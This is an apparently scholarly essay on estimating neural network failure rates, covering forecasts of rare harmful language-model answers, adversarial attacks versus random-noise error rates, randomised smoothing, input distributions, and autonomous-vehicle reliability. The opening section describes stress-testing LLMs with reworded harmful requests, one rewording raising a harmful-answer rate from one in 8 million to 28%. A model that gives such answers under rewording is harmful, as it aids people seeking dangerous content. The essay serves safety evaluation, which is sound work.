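A company may test a model on 1,000 queries and then use it to answer billions. If the model fails on none of the 1,000, the 3/n rule bounds its failure rate at about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A tighter bound requires an assumption about the untested queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if no harmful answer has appeared. They then forecast how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. They assume that its logarithm shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold, as extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so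 the forecast is about 10^(−2.7), or 1 in 500, for 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.8), or 1 in 60, for 100,000. In practice, they fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they forecast the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, they came that close 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

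A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key piece of the instructions. Its average error was only a factor of about 1.5, although the probabilities were higher.

These forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue to billions of queries, but generating that many to check was too expensive. Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory, with their own estimates of the rates, and report accurate forecasts. They used 30% of their 7,725 rephrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, a set only a little more than twice as large.

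Both groups drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real users may behave differently, especially if they adapt their queries to the model. Small differences in wording can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in 8 million attempts as originally worded, but 28% of the time with the worst rewording.

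## Whether rare counterexamples matter when someone is looking for them

A violation rate describes how often a property fails when inputs are drawn at random, but an attacker deliberately picks inputs that make it fail. A user who wants a harmful answer from a language model, for example, can try many wordings of a request and keep the one that works most often.

If the small network outputs ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9998), random sampling needs 50 million draws on average to find a counterexample. An attacker who knows the network can see that the sum inside the ReLU grows with both inputs. Starting from (0.5, 0.5) and raising both inputs by 0.1 at a time, the attacker reaches a counterexample at (1, 1) in five steps. If the constant is 1.8 instead, random sampling needs only 50 draws on average, while the attacker still needs five steps.

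Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers, also moves in small steps towards more error, without leaving the perturbation ball.

Even an attacker who can only guess has better odds than the rarity of counterexamples suggests. At 0.003 seconds per input, someone with a copy of the network needs about 50 minutes on average to find a counterexample that occurs once in a million inputs. The attacker loses almost nothing on failed guesses and can keep reusing the successful one.

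Webb and colleagues concede that the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are when there is an "explicit and effective adversary". Their method, multi-level splitting, may miss the counterexamples that exist in that case, because counterexamples can occupy a smaller share of the inputs than its preset minimum, or a share of exactly zero. They still recommend the method where failures arise by chance.

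Unlike a proof, a low violation rate doesn't rule out an attack. It would still offer some protection if rare counterexamples also tended to be far away.

### Density and distance

A classifier with fewer counterexamples is not necessarily harder to attack. In the example that Baluta and colleagues sketch, random changes across the full ball would cause more errors in classifier A than in classifier B, but B's nearest counterexample is closer. An attacker who can make only small changes would therefore succeed against B and fail against A.

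To compare the two measures on real networks, Baluta and colleagues defined an image's "adversarial hardness" as the largest perturbation size at which their tool PROVERO still reports that at most 0.1% of the ball consists of counterexamples. They then ran two attacks, PGD and C&W, on 25 images for each of 38 networks, looking for the smallest perturbation that succeeded on each image. Harder images usually needed larger perturbations, with an average correlation of 0.86 for PGD and 0.84 for C&W, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

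The relationship was weaker for the five large ImageNet classifiers, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.65. For one of them, Inception-v3, the correlation with PGD was only 0.58, so hardness accounted for about a third of the variation in attack distance.

Baluta and colleagues suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks. But they calculated each correlation across images within a single network, so a high correlation doesn't show that hardness ranks networks correctly. Correlation is also unaffected by scale. If every nearest counterexample were ten times closer, the correlations would be the same, but the networks would be much easier to attack. The attacks also don't establish the true distances, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller change. Baluta and colleagues caution that hardness is not the distance to the nearest counterexample, and regard the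 two as complementary.

Accuracy under attack records only whether the attack succeeded, so *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) also measures adversarial sparsity, the average distance to the nearest "attackable point" in the ball.

### Why rare errors are often close

There is a geometric reason to expect density and distance to be related. Suppose we add Gaussian noise of scale σ to every colour value of an image, and that the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. This part is a single bell-curve number of scale σ, however many pixels the image has. If the boundary is a distance d away, the error rate is the chance that this number exceeds d, so

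d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An error rate of 1% puts the nearest error 2.33σ away, a rate of one in a million puts it 4.75σ away, and a rate of one in a billion puts it 6σ away.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical length of the noise is σ times the square root of this number, or about 388σ. If one noisy copy in a million causes an error, an attacker can cause an error with a change about 1/82 as long as the typical noise.

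Making errors rarer moves the nearest one farther away, but very slowly. Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance. Doubling it again would require a rate of about one in 10²¹. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example for ImageNet. With heavy noise of scale 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away, and changes smaller than 5 are almost imperceptible in these photographs. Nobody could confirm such a rate by plain sampling, because the 3/n rule requires 3 × 10¹⁵ draws without a failure, which would take almost 300,000 years at 0.003 seconds each.

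Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were further away than predicted. The test supports the formula at an error rate of 1%, but the 4.75σ figure comes from extrapolating it to errors 10,000 times rarer.

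Individual images can also deviate a lot. For a photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", which implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189, but it also found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that doesn't require a flat boundary. If the error rate under noise, μ, is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For an error rate of one in a million, that distance is 4.75σ. Ford and colleagues checked five classifiers and found them close to this limit, so the main remaining way to move errors farther from noisy images is to make errors rarer.

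The theorem gives no comparable bound for the clean image. Suppose a classifier is wrong at every point more than 391.3σ from the clean image and right everywhere else. About one noisy copy in a million lands that far away. A typical copy, at 388σ, is only about 3.4σ from an error, as the theorem requires, while the clean image is 391.3σ from one. Conversely, a tiny error region right beside the clean image would hardly affect the error rate, because almost all noisy copies land about 388σ away. A low error rate under noise therefore can't rule out a successful attack.

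Ford and colleagues found that the relation failed for a real network, a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist small attacks. It labelled 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Earlier researchers had observed that this classifier seems to convert each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but doesn't help with larger noise.

Noise tests are still useful to people who study attacks. Several published defences stopped attacks like PGD only by making gradients uninformative, and the counterexamples remained. Ford and colleagues tested these defences with random noise and found no improvement over an undefended network. The defences' developers could have discovered the problem with the same test.

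### A frequency that guarantees the worst case

Randomised smoothing uses the same geometry, but it replaces the classifier with one for which the relation is certain, a vote by the original network over many noisy copies of the image. Suppose the network gives the winning label with probability p, which is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed label then stays the same for every change shorter than

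σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Their proof bounds the damage an attacker can do by moving the image a distance d, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Of the networks that give the label with probability p before the move, the one whose probability falls furthest has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half until d reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). Ford and colleagues use a flat boundary only as an approximation, but here it is the worst case, so the result holds for any network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone can't justify a larger radius.

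If the original network mislabels one noisy copy in a million, no change to the image shorter than 4.75σ can alter the smoothed classifier's label. This guarantee does not cover the original network, which may have a counterexample very close to the image.

In practice, p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues usually ran 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the guaranteed radius is only about 3.8σ, and reaching 4.75σ would take about 6.9 million copies. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while predicting its label from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

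More noise gives larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, with an ordinary accuracy of 44%. For scale, a change of length 1 can alter one colour value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

An attacker can still often force the classifier to abstain inside the guaranteed radius by choosing a change that makes the vote almost even, because a sample of copies then no longer shows which label is ahead. The classifier abstained less often on unaltered photographs, at a rate of 12% with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

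*LipNeXt* (2026), which builds networks with deterministic guarantees instead, criticises smoothing for the computation it requires and the possibility of false certificates, and calls even a 0.1% error probability unsuitable for security-critical uses. This objection has some force when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, because each attempt draws new noise. If every attempt had a 0.1% chance of producing a wrong label, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 700 attempts. But when all the copies agree, reducing the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for a given radius. Certification is also getting faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from treating the network as locally linear.

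Baluta and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee on PixelDP, an earlier smoothing method. For 25 CIFAR-10 images, they used PROVERO to measure adversarial density at five times the distance PixelDP had certified. They report a density below 1%, although PROVERO's margin of error meant the test could rule out only densities above 2%. Even a density well below 1% leaves many counterexamples for an attacker, so the result doesn't show that PixelDP's certificates were too cautious.

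### Training against chance, attack or both

Developers who can't remove every counterexample can train a network to make them rarer, harder to reach, or both. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks and seven image datasets. The table shows five of the methods on CIFAR-10, all with the same network design. The two middle columns give the average probability that an image's label stays the same after random changes of up to 0.03 or 0.12 in each colour value, where colour values range from 0 to 1. These columns cover only images that the network labels correctly before the change.

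| Training method | Correct on unaltered images | Label survives random changes up to 0.03 | Label survives random changes up to 0.12 | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Worst of the random changes (CVaR) | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial, aimed at density (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 44.0% |

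The first row is the clearest evidence that attackers can find counterexamples even when they are rare. For about 90% of the images that the ordinary network labelled correctly, at most 1% of random changes up to 0.03 altered the label. AutoAttack still defeated the network on every image. Training with random noise cut the failure rate from 2.4% to 0.9% but gave no protection against AutoAttack.

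Adversarial training made failures rarer still, at 0.4%, and the network also withstood AutoAttack on almost half of the images. AT-PR, which trains on the counterexample with the largest region of other counterexamples around it, did about as well on both measures. However, each pass through the training data took 160 seconds with AT-PR, compared with 30 for PGD and 3 for random noise.

Robey and colleagues proposed CVaR, a method for tolerating a small share of failures. Its accuracy was 41.8% under a ten-step PGD attack, 33.5% under a twenty-step one, and zero under AutoAttack, so surviving a weak attack is poor evidence of robustness.

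Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness to random changes generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for methods aimed at random changes alone. But the adversarially trained network mislabels 16.2% of unaltered images, about three times as many as the ordinary one, and the middle columns leave those images out. Multiplying those columns by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of all images labeled correctly both before and after the change. With random changes of up to 0.03, that share is 93.3% for the noise-trained network and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. With changes of up to 0.12, the shares are 66.4% and 79.5%. Someone who expects only slight random changes and no attackers would therefore do better with noise training.

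At still larger random changes, training that aims to make counterexamples rare can beat adversarial training, but it leaves the network more vulnerable to attack. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) draw training examples at random, favouring inputs that are close to the original image and likely to fool the network, then give less weight to the most extreme ones. On CIFAR-10, their network's labels stayed the same under 80.6% of random changes at a scale of 0.2, compared with 77.0% after PGD training. At a scale of 0.1, the gain was just 0.3 percentage points. Under a PGD attack, their network's accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-trained network.

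They attribute the trade-off to the lower weight on extreme examples, which stops the network from concentrating on the worst case. But their comparisons suggest that the random sampling matters more. Without the weighting, accuracy under attack was still only 32.2%, and the network achieved about three-quarters of the gain in robustness to random changes. When they added the weighting to ordinary PGD training instead, accuracy under attack hardly changed, and robustness to random changes fell slightly.

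The sacrifice isn't always necessary either. On a larger network, a variant of adversarial training called MART did almost as well as the new method against random changes at a scale of 0.2 (81.9% compared with 82.2%) and much better under attack (46.8% compared with 31.9%). However, MART labelled only 69.9% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 78.3% for the new method.

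## How the result depends on which inputs are counted

An attacker doesn't care how common counterexamples are, but when failures happen by chance, the violation rate depends on how often counterexamples occur among the inputs counted. Two people can therefore correctly report very different violation rates for the same network and property if they count different inputs.

### One network, three violation rates

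The small network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.8) should output zero, but it violates this property in a triangle at the corner (1, 1) of the unit square. When every point of the square counts equally, the violation rate is the triangle's area, 2%.

Now suppose that large values are more common, and that the probability density at each point is 4·x1·x2. The violation rate is the integral of this density over the triangle. If u = 1 − x1 and v = 1 − x2, the triangle is the region where u + v is less than 0.2, and the integral is

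∫∫ 4(1 − u)(1 − v) du dv = 4 × (0.02 − 0.00267 + 0.00007) ≈ 0.07.

If small values are more common instead, with density 4(1 − x1)(1 − x2) = 4uv, only the last term remains, and the rate is 4 × 0.00007, or about 0.03%.

| Density | Violation rate | Passes if θ is 5% | Passes if θ is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | 2% | yes | no |
| 4·x1·x2 | 7% | no | no |
| 4(1 − x1)(1 − x2) | 0.03% | yes | yes |

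The network and the property are the same in every row, but the highest rate is about 260 times the lowest. The network's failure rate is undefined until an input distribution is specified.

Equal weighting isn't a neutral default either, because it depends on how the inputs are recorded. Suppose x1 and x2 are speeds, and an engineer records their squares because kinetic energy is proportional to speed squared. Weighting all values of the squares equally gives the speeds a density of 4·x1·x2, which raises the "uniform" violation rate from 2% to 7%.

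The choice of inputs can change the result even more for real networks. The attack on the trojaned network described earlier succeeded about 400 times as often on test images with the trigger as on all possible images with it.

### Why tools weight inputs equally

Weighting all inputs equally requires no data and reduces the violation rate to a count or volume. Baluta and colleagues acknowledge that NPAQ's counting implicitly assumes a uniform distribution. Weighted counting would allow other distributions, but they leave it for future work.

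Sampling tools need only a way to draw inputs, so changing the distribution means changing only the sampler. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which checks networks after a compiler has optimised them, states every verdict for a named input distribution. Despite this flexibility, 12 of the 15 studies that Zhao lists add simple random noise within a fixed distance. Two others use changes such as rotation, and one alters characters in a text.

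Uniform noise changes each pixel value independently, whereas stronger sunlight brightens them all together. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so if none is near its limit, the chance that uniform noise raises all of them is 1 in 2³⁰⁷², or about 1 in 10⁹²⁵. A raindrop or a smudge on the lens changes a patch of neighbouring pixels, often by so much that the image falls outside the perturbation ball.

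People who test driving software treat sensor faults and weather as separate problems. *Safety2Drive* (2025) lists 20 kinds of corruption, classing uniform noise as a sensor fault and snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight as weather. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes a similar division. *DRIVE-C* (2026) adds glare and partly blocked views, and *PriorEye* (2026) overlays fingerprints and handprints on the camera image. Such tests show how well a network performs under each corruption, but calculating a violation rate also requires knowing how often each one occurs.

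### What a rate of e⁻²⁵⁰ means

The choice of distribution also affects how to interpret the extremely low rates in one of Webb and colleagues' experiments. They added uniform noise to images of handwritten digits and treated any rate below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, as zero.

These images have 784 pixels. If we shrink the perturbation ball to 72% of its radius, the smaller ball has 0.72⁷⁸⁴ of the original volume, which is about e⁻²⁵⁸. Every image in the smaller ball could therefore be a counterexample while the rate for the original ball stayed below the cut-off. In that case, someone who expected changes of up to 0.1 per pixel would get a rate of zero, but would get 100% if they expected changes of up to 0.072.

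A result below the cut-off therefore means that uniform noise of one particular size almost never causes a failure. The failure rate on images in use can still be far higher than one in 10¹⁰⁹. If one image in a million has a smudge on it, and the network fails on half of those, it fails on at least one image in 2 million.

The same experiment shows that the size of the noise can affect whether a network seems to be improving. Webb and colleagues measured a network's robustness repeatedly while training it to withstand small changes to its inputs. Robustness to changes of up to 0.2 improved, but robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

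### Weights estimated from data

The obvious remedy is to use the operational distribution, which weights inputs by how often the system meets them in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimate it from data. They divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same right label. To estimate a cell's weight, they place a small bell curve on each data point and add the curves up. They then run the network on random inputs from each cell, and calculate

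violation rate = sum over all cells of (cell's weight × cell's error rate).

For images, there would be far too many cells to test, so they train a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divide that smaller space into cells, and test only the cells with the most weight.

| Data | Error on test set | Cells weighted equally | Cells weighted by estimated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
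| Points in a square, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points in a square, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the main example, the weights increase the rate because the network's errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where the data are densest. The weights cut the rate by about two-thirds for the digits but make little difference for the photographs, whose estimated distribution is nearly flat.

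The test-set errors in the first column are a reason to doubt these estimates. If the data represent actual use, as Zhao and colleagues assume, the test-set error also estimates the operational rate, yet it is almost four times the weighted estimate in the main example and almost ten times for the sparse data. One likely reason is that when a cell contains no data, the method treats the network's most common answer there as correct, so a network that is consistently wrong in that cell gets a perfect score for it. The gap is smallest for the dense data, which fits this explanation.

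In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the method and apply it to a simulated underwater vehicle and a small ground robot. For images, they choose data points at random, measure the error rate in a ball around each, and average the results using the estimated weights. This weighting seems to count frequency twice. If 90% of the images in use are of one kind, about 90% of the data points will be too, so a plain average already has the right weights. Giving the common kind nine times the weight of the other raises its share from 90% to almost 99%.

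Even after that correction, the method assumes that the data represents future use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, since developers often collect balanced training data so that a network does well on every category. They suggest adjusting the data with expert knowledge, records from similar products, or simulation. Adjusting the data is easier than collecting more test data because the images don't need labels. They also assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, so the method still uses uniform noise, but on a smaller scale.

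Knowing the operational distribution would also help with debugging. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers who ignore the distribution are likely to waste effort on counterexamples that are unrealistic or very rare.

### Rotation, blur and other realistic changes

Another remedy is to replace pixel noise with changes that cameras produce. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, give the example of a car's camera that shakes on a bumpy road and takes rotated or blurred pictures. Their tool draws random settings for the change, such as the angle of rotation, and estimates how often the network's label stays the same. It uses a bound that remains valid even if the tester decides during the test how many samples to draw.

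Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, do something similar for rotation, shifts, scaling, brightness and contrast. They measure how far the network's scores move compared with how far they would have to move to change the label. If the scores move very little, this can give a tighter bound than counting label changes, but it requires assuming that the movements aren't too erratic.

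Both methods require choosing a distribution over only one or two numbers, instead of over thousands of pixel values. An engineer could measure how much a car's camera tilts, but could hardly measure the joint distribution of all its pixels.

Someone still has to choose the distribution of those numbers. Pautov and colleagues rotate photographs by up to 10° in either direction and handwritten digits by up to 50°. Suppose a network fails on a digit whenever the tilt exceeds 40°. If all angles up to 50° are equally likely, the violation rate is 20%. The rate is zero if the range stops at 40°, and about 1 in 16,000 if the angles follow a bell curve centred on 0° with a standard deviation of 10°. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend criticise earlier statistical methods for requiring assumptions about the network or the input distribution, but their own result also depends on how they draw the settings.

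### The worst distribution in a family

If nobody knows the right distribution, one can consider a family of them and report the worst result. For the small network, the worst violation rate across the three densities in the first table is 7%.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to image classifiers. They prove that if the family includes every possible distribution, the result is the same as for exhaustive verification, since one of the distributions puts all its weight on a single counterexample. To get a less extreme answer, they restrict the family to mixtures of a few bell curves. They train a small network to find the mixture that causes the most failures, then enlarge its coarse patterns to the size of the image. For CIFAR-10 photographs that two standard classifiers labelled correctly, the table shows how often each classifier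 kept the right label when each colour value could change by up to 16/255 of its range.

| Changes drawn from | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| Worst mixture found | 76.3% | 86.8% |
| AutoAttack (deliberate attack) | 0% | 0% |

For ResNet18, the worst mixture causes more than eight times as many failures as uniform noise. ResNet18 also ranks ahead under random noise but behind under the worst mixture.

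Wang and colleagues' search often missed the worst mixture, and their measure is conservative, as they describe it, only when the search finds that mixture. ResNet18 kept the right label 84.2% of the time when the mixture could depend on the image, but 73.3% when the same mixture had to serve for all images. Mixtures that can depend on the image include those that don't, so the true minimum for the first search can't be higher than for the second. Similarly, ResNet50's score fell from 86.8% to 80.1% when the search used image features from ResNet18 instead of ResNet50. The published scores are therefore upper limits on the worst case, and a better search could lower them.

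The method also keeps the limit of 16/255 per colour value, so it leaves out most smudges and raindrops. It requires choosing a family of distributions instead of a single one, which is easier to defend but still affects the answer.

### When the inputs change

Even a perfect estimate of the operational distribution can go out of date. Suppose a network misses 0.1% of pedestrians on clear days and 5% in snow. If 1% of last year's pictures showed snow, the overall miss rate was 0.15%. If the car moves to a region where 10% of pictures show snow, the rate rises to 0.59%, although the network hasn't changed. A 99% statistical guarantee doesn't cover this change, because it accounts only for random error in sampling from last year's distribution.

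When only the mix of conditions changes, one can recalculate the rate with new weights. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as it was in the test, the rate in use is at most c times the measured rate. For example, the density 4·x1·x2 is never above 4, so a rate of 2% with equal weights can be at most 8% under that density. The actual rate is 7%. But if the new roads have a kind of sign that was absent from the old ones, c is infinite and the old measurement gives no bound.

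Dong and colleagues propose updating the operational distribution while the system runs and using a detector for sudden changes. These methods can detect a change in the inputs without labels, but they can't show whether the network handles the new inputs correctly. The detector can also react only after some of the new inputs have arrived.

### Proofs need an input set but no weights

A proof that the property always holds depends less on which inputs are counted. For example, if the small network's constant is 2.1 instead of 1.8, the output is zero everywhere in the unit square, so the violation rate is zero under every distribution on the square.

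People who prefer to measure can reply that someone had to choose the square. If a sensor reports x1 = 1.2 and x2 = 1, the sum is 2.2 and the property fails. Webb and colleagues note that formal verification looks for counterexamples only in a "constrained subset" of the possible inputs. A proof that no small pixel change alters the label of a photograph doesn't cover a photograph of the same scene in the rain.

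This reply is correct, but the proof's assumption is easier to check. A controller can compare each input with the limits of the proof and hand over to a backup system if the input is outside them, whereas no single input can show that the distribution has changed. For a controller with only a few inputs, a proof is therefore much easier to keep valid than a measured frequency.

Some of this advantage carries over to violation rates if the tool also reports where the property holds. In the earlier example, interval arithmetic settled all but 7 of the 256 small squares, and those results don't depend on how the inputs are weighted. When the distribution changes, one only has to add up the squares' new weights to get a guaranteed range for the violation rate, which is 4.2% to 12.8% for the density 4·x1·x2 and 0.01% to 0.11% for 4(1 − x1)(1 − x2).

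For camera images, checking that an input is in the set covered by the proof is easy but of little use, because almost every new image lies outside the small balls that robustness proofs cover.

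## From a network's error rate to a vehicle's accident rate

Even when a violation rate covers the right inputs and weights them correctly, it measures only how often a network's output is wrong. Someone deciding whether to ride in a self-driving car wants to know how often the car crashes. The two rates can differ because missing a pedestrian may do no harm if the network detects the same person a tenth of a second later, and a car can crash even though every network in it met its requirements.

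Reliability engineers therefore treat safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. They add that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check a system against its safety requirements; the fault has always been in the requirements. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A proof and a violation rate both take the property as given, so neither would reveal that it was the wrong property to check.

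According to Zhao, engineers who want to use a network's violation rate as one input to a safety argument first need a measure for the whole system. For a system that runs continuously, such as flight control, this is usually the number of failures per hour. For one that acts only when needed, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, it is the probability of failure on demand. They then have to express that measure in terms of the network's violation rate and carry the uncertainty through the calculation. Zhao considers a rigorous method for this an open problem.

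### From frames to hours

The simplest conversion treats every wrong output as a system failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, assume that a program fails on each input with probability p, independently of the others, and receives K inputs an hour. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is then

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt),

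which is close to pKt when that product is small. A network that processes 10 camera frames a second receives 36,000 an hour. If it makes one error per million frames, that is 0.036 errors an hour, or one every 28 hours.

Carmakers aim for far fewer failures. One practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), who works on driver assistance, has a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If every error did harm, a network processing 36,000 frames per hour could make at most 10⁻⁸ / 36,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹³ errors per frame. That rate is over 3 million times lower than one in a million.

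By the 3/n rule, confirming such a rate requires about 10¹³ frames without an error. At 0.003 seconds per frame, a thousand graphics cards could process them in about a year, so the computation is feasible for a large company. The frames are harder to get, because one camera would need 34,000 years to record them, and someone would have to know the right output for each.

### Errors in consecutive frames

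A well-designed car doesn't crash because of a single wrong frame, because its software tracks objects over time. If the network misses a pedestrian in one frame, the software can still estimate where the pedestrian is from earlier frames. Suppose the car does something dangerous only after three consecutive errors. If errors are independent and occur once per million frames, then at 36,000 frames an hour, three in a row happen about 36,000 × 10⁻¹⁸ = 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ times an hour, far below the target.

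But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so a network that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong. Suppose each error has a 90% chance of being followed by another, while the overall error rate is still one in a million frames. A run of errors then begins once in 10 million frames, and 81% of runs last at least three frames. This gives 36,000 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.81 ≈ 0.003 dangerous events an hour, or one every two weeks of continuous driving. That is almost 300,000 times the target, with the same error rate per frame.

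Many errors are harmless, such as missing a pedestrian who is standing well away from the road. If only one error in 10,000 does harm, the network can make 10,000 times as many errors as it could if every error did harm. But engineers then have to estimate the harmful share, which requires records that distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study what happens when operational records don't show which failures were dangerous. They consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, intervenes twice unnecessarily and twice fails to intervene when it should. A log that records only the total of four failures doesn't show how many were dangerous. They find that even cautious attempts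 to use such data can make software look safer than it is. Even with better logs, nobody can observe what would have happened if the monitor hadn't braked, so analysts have to reconstruct it by simulation.

### Redundancy and shared failures

Engineers can also add a second sensor or a second program, in the hope that they won't both fail at once. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote once a second, each wrong with probability one in a million. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per vote, or 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If all three always fail on the same inputs, the probability is 0.0036 per hour, more than 300,000 times higher.

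Separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and their failures coincided far more often than they would have if the versions had failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others for every version of a program. For example, suppose 1% of a car's journeys take place in thick fog, where each of two detectors misses 10% of pedestrians, and that neither misses any in clear weather. Each detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians overall, so if their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But fog affects both detectors. Even if their errors are independent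 within the fog, both miss 1% of pedestrians there, which is one in 10,000 overall.

It is hard to show that shared failures are rare enough. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it.

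Cameras, radar and laser scanners rely on different physics, so they probably share fewer failures than programs written from the same specification. Bloomfield and Rushby think that this kind of diversity improves safety, but that the improvement is hard to quantify. They also recommend adding a guard, a simpler component that checks the main one's behaviour and that engineers can verify thoroughly. A guard could brake whenever a radar detects something solid within the stopping distance, without having to recognise a pedestrian. Engineers could then try to prove that the guard's logic is correct and merely measure how often the network fails.

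If the network causes 0.003 dangerous events an hour and the guard misses one in 1,000 of them, 3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour remain, which is still 300 times the target. That one-in-1,000 rate must also hold when the network has already failed. A guard tested only in clear weather may do much worse in the conditions that make the network fail.

### How much testing a very low rate requires

Testing the whole system avoids these conversions. Butler and Finelli calculated how long this would take for an aircraft system whose probability of failure in a 10-hour flight is 10⁻⁹. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

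Extrapolating from earlier bug fixes doesn't help much. For one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement at 10 inputs a second, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

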